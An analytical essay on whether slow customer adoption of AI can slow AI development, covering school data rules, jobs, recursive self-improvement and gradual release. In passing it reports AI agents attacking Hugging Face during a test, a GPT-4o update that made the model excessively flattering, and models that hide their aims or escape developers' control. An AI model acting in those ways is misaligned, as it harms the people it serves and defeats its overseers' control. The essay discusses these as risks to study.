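Customers' conversations can show a developer what people want from a model and where it fails, but it is unclear how this affects the pace of development. Cunningham and colleagues accept that a shortage of good data could hold models back, but they also cite research finding that better methods mostly let developers get more from the data they have. They list the share of research spending that goes to data among the biggest unknowns.

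Schools can keep their data out of AI training without slowing adoption. The Allentown district in Pennsylvania requires sellers to state that they won't train models on student data, and New York City forbids such training, according to States Newsroom. Neither rule covers a student's personal account. If students at a school that bans AI turned to free chatbots at home, they could end up giving developers more data than students at a school with a strict contract.

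The argument about dependence is more speculative. The dependence that Common Dreams warns of in universities could also affect politics. A government would find it harder to order a model withdrawn if hospitals, banks and schools all relied on it, and those institutions might lobby against the order. Some customers will fight for faster progress, as subscribers did when they sued AI companies over the alleged slowdown agreement.

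But an institution that depends on today's model doesn't necessarily need a stronger one, and a ban on larger training runs would leave its service in place. Slower adoption would therefore do more to keep it politically possible to recall or ban existing models than to help a pause in training. It would help most if large employers held back, because they have more political influence than a school district.

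### Where each risk arises

Slower adoption can be worthwhile even if it doesn't slow development, because some harms happen only when people use a model. An institution can prevent those harms by using the model less or differently.

| Harm | Where it arises | What an adopter can do |
|---|---|---|
| Students learn less | Schoolwork done with a chatbot | Change the tool, the homework or the exam |
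| Students lose privacy | Data passed to a seller | Refuse the tool or restrict the data by contract |
| Workers lose their jobs | An employer replacing staff with AI | Keep the staff, unless cheaper rivals take the business |
| Criminals misuse a model | After release, among other users | Improve its own defences, since refusing AI won't stop criminals |
| Developers lose control of a model | Training, testing or internal use | Almost nothing |

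Whether an organization can protect jobs by holding back on AI depends partly on its competition. A hospital can protect its receptionists' jobs directly by keeping them, but a translation agency that keeps its human translators may lose its customers to one that doesn't, so protecting translators' jobs may need an industry agreement or a law.

The last row covers the risks that worry most supporters of a pause. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer could have refused the product. In an August post quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI acknowledged that stronger models are also more dangerous to build and test inside the company. A school can't reduce those risks by waiting to buy the finished model.

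### Developers as adopters

AI developers' use of their own models bears more directly on recursive self-improvement than adoption by anyone else. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, according to Financial Express. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to "close the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. If he is right, a developer has a stronger reason than any of its customers to adopt its models quickly.

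Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress could keep accelerating without more human researchers or training compute if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, and is rising. They call the calculation rough, and it relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

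If the gain passed 15 per cent, customers would have even less influence. Developers could then speed up for a time with the chips they already had, so a loss of revenue might come too late to matter. A shortage of chips or ideas could still stop the acceleration. Anthropic's 14-day wait, by contrast, limits adoption where it feeds into research. Of all decisions to adopt AI slowly, this kind affects the pace of development most directly.

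### The case for gradual release

Some people think early use makes AI safer. In his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, Sam Altman argued for releasing successively stronger systems so that people and institutions could adapt gradually. Developers would also learn from faults that their own tests missed. In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, excessively flattering. The company's tests had looked good, but users noticed the problem within days and OpenAI withdrew the update.

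Customer use can reveal rare faults that testing misses, even if most customers wait to adopt. If a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000, testers who hold 10,000 conversations have only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. In a million conversations with customers, it would appear about ten times. If nine-tenths of customers waited, reducing ten million conversations to one million, those conversations would still reveal the fault, and a cautious school could learn from them.

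Developers learn most from release about faults that users can see and society can survive. Release is a poor way to discover that a model hides its aims or can cause a catastrophe on its first attempt, and it comes too late to help with accidents in training. Gradual release is a good reason to keep the steps between models small, but it doesn't settle how quickly a developer should take them.

Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India. If each model came out a year late, schools and other customers would have more time to prepare. But the company's staff could still use their latest model to build the next one, and outsiders would know less about what the current model could do. Withholding models therefore helps limit misuse and disruption, but it could make risks inside the laboratory harder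 to notice.

Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, reported that Musk has also proposed giving rivals early access to one another's models to look for security risks before release. This could replace some of the testing that customers now do. Rivals would have a reason to find faults, but also to exaggerate them. To catch dangers in internal use, they would have to examine a model before its developer started using it.

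### What would show an effect

Anthropic postponed a training run over security concerns while demand for Claude was rising, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. The delay is therefore not evidence that customers can slow development.

Better evidence would be a case in which a developer's revenue fell well short of its plans and it then cancelled computing contracts or shrank its training runs, citing the lack of revenue. Its models would also have to improve more slowly afterwards. Because companies order computing capacity far ahead, a drop in spending in 2027 might not affect their models until 2028 or later.

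Researchers would also need to compare the developer with other companies, because a new law or a shortage of ideas could slow them all. Suppose the developer's yearly gain on a capability index fell from 15 points to 10, while the gain at a company that earns its money from advertising fell from 15 to 14. Lost customers could then explain about four points of the developer's five-point drop. If the developer instead used its idle chips for research and its models improved faster, slower adoption would have sped up development.
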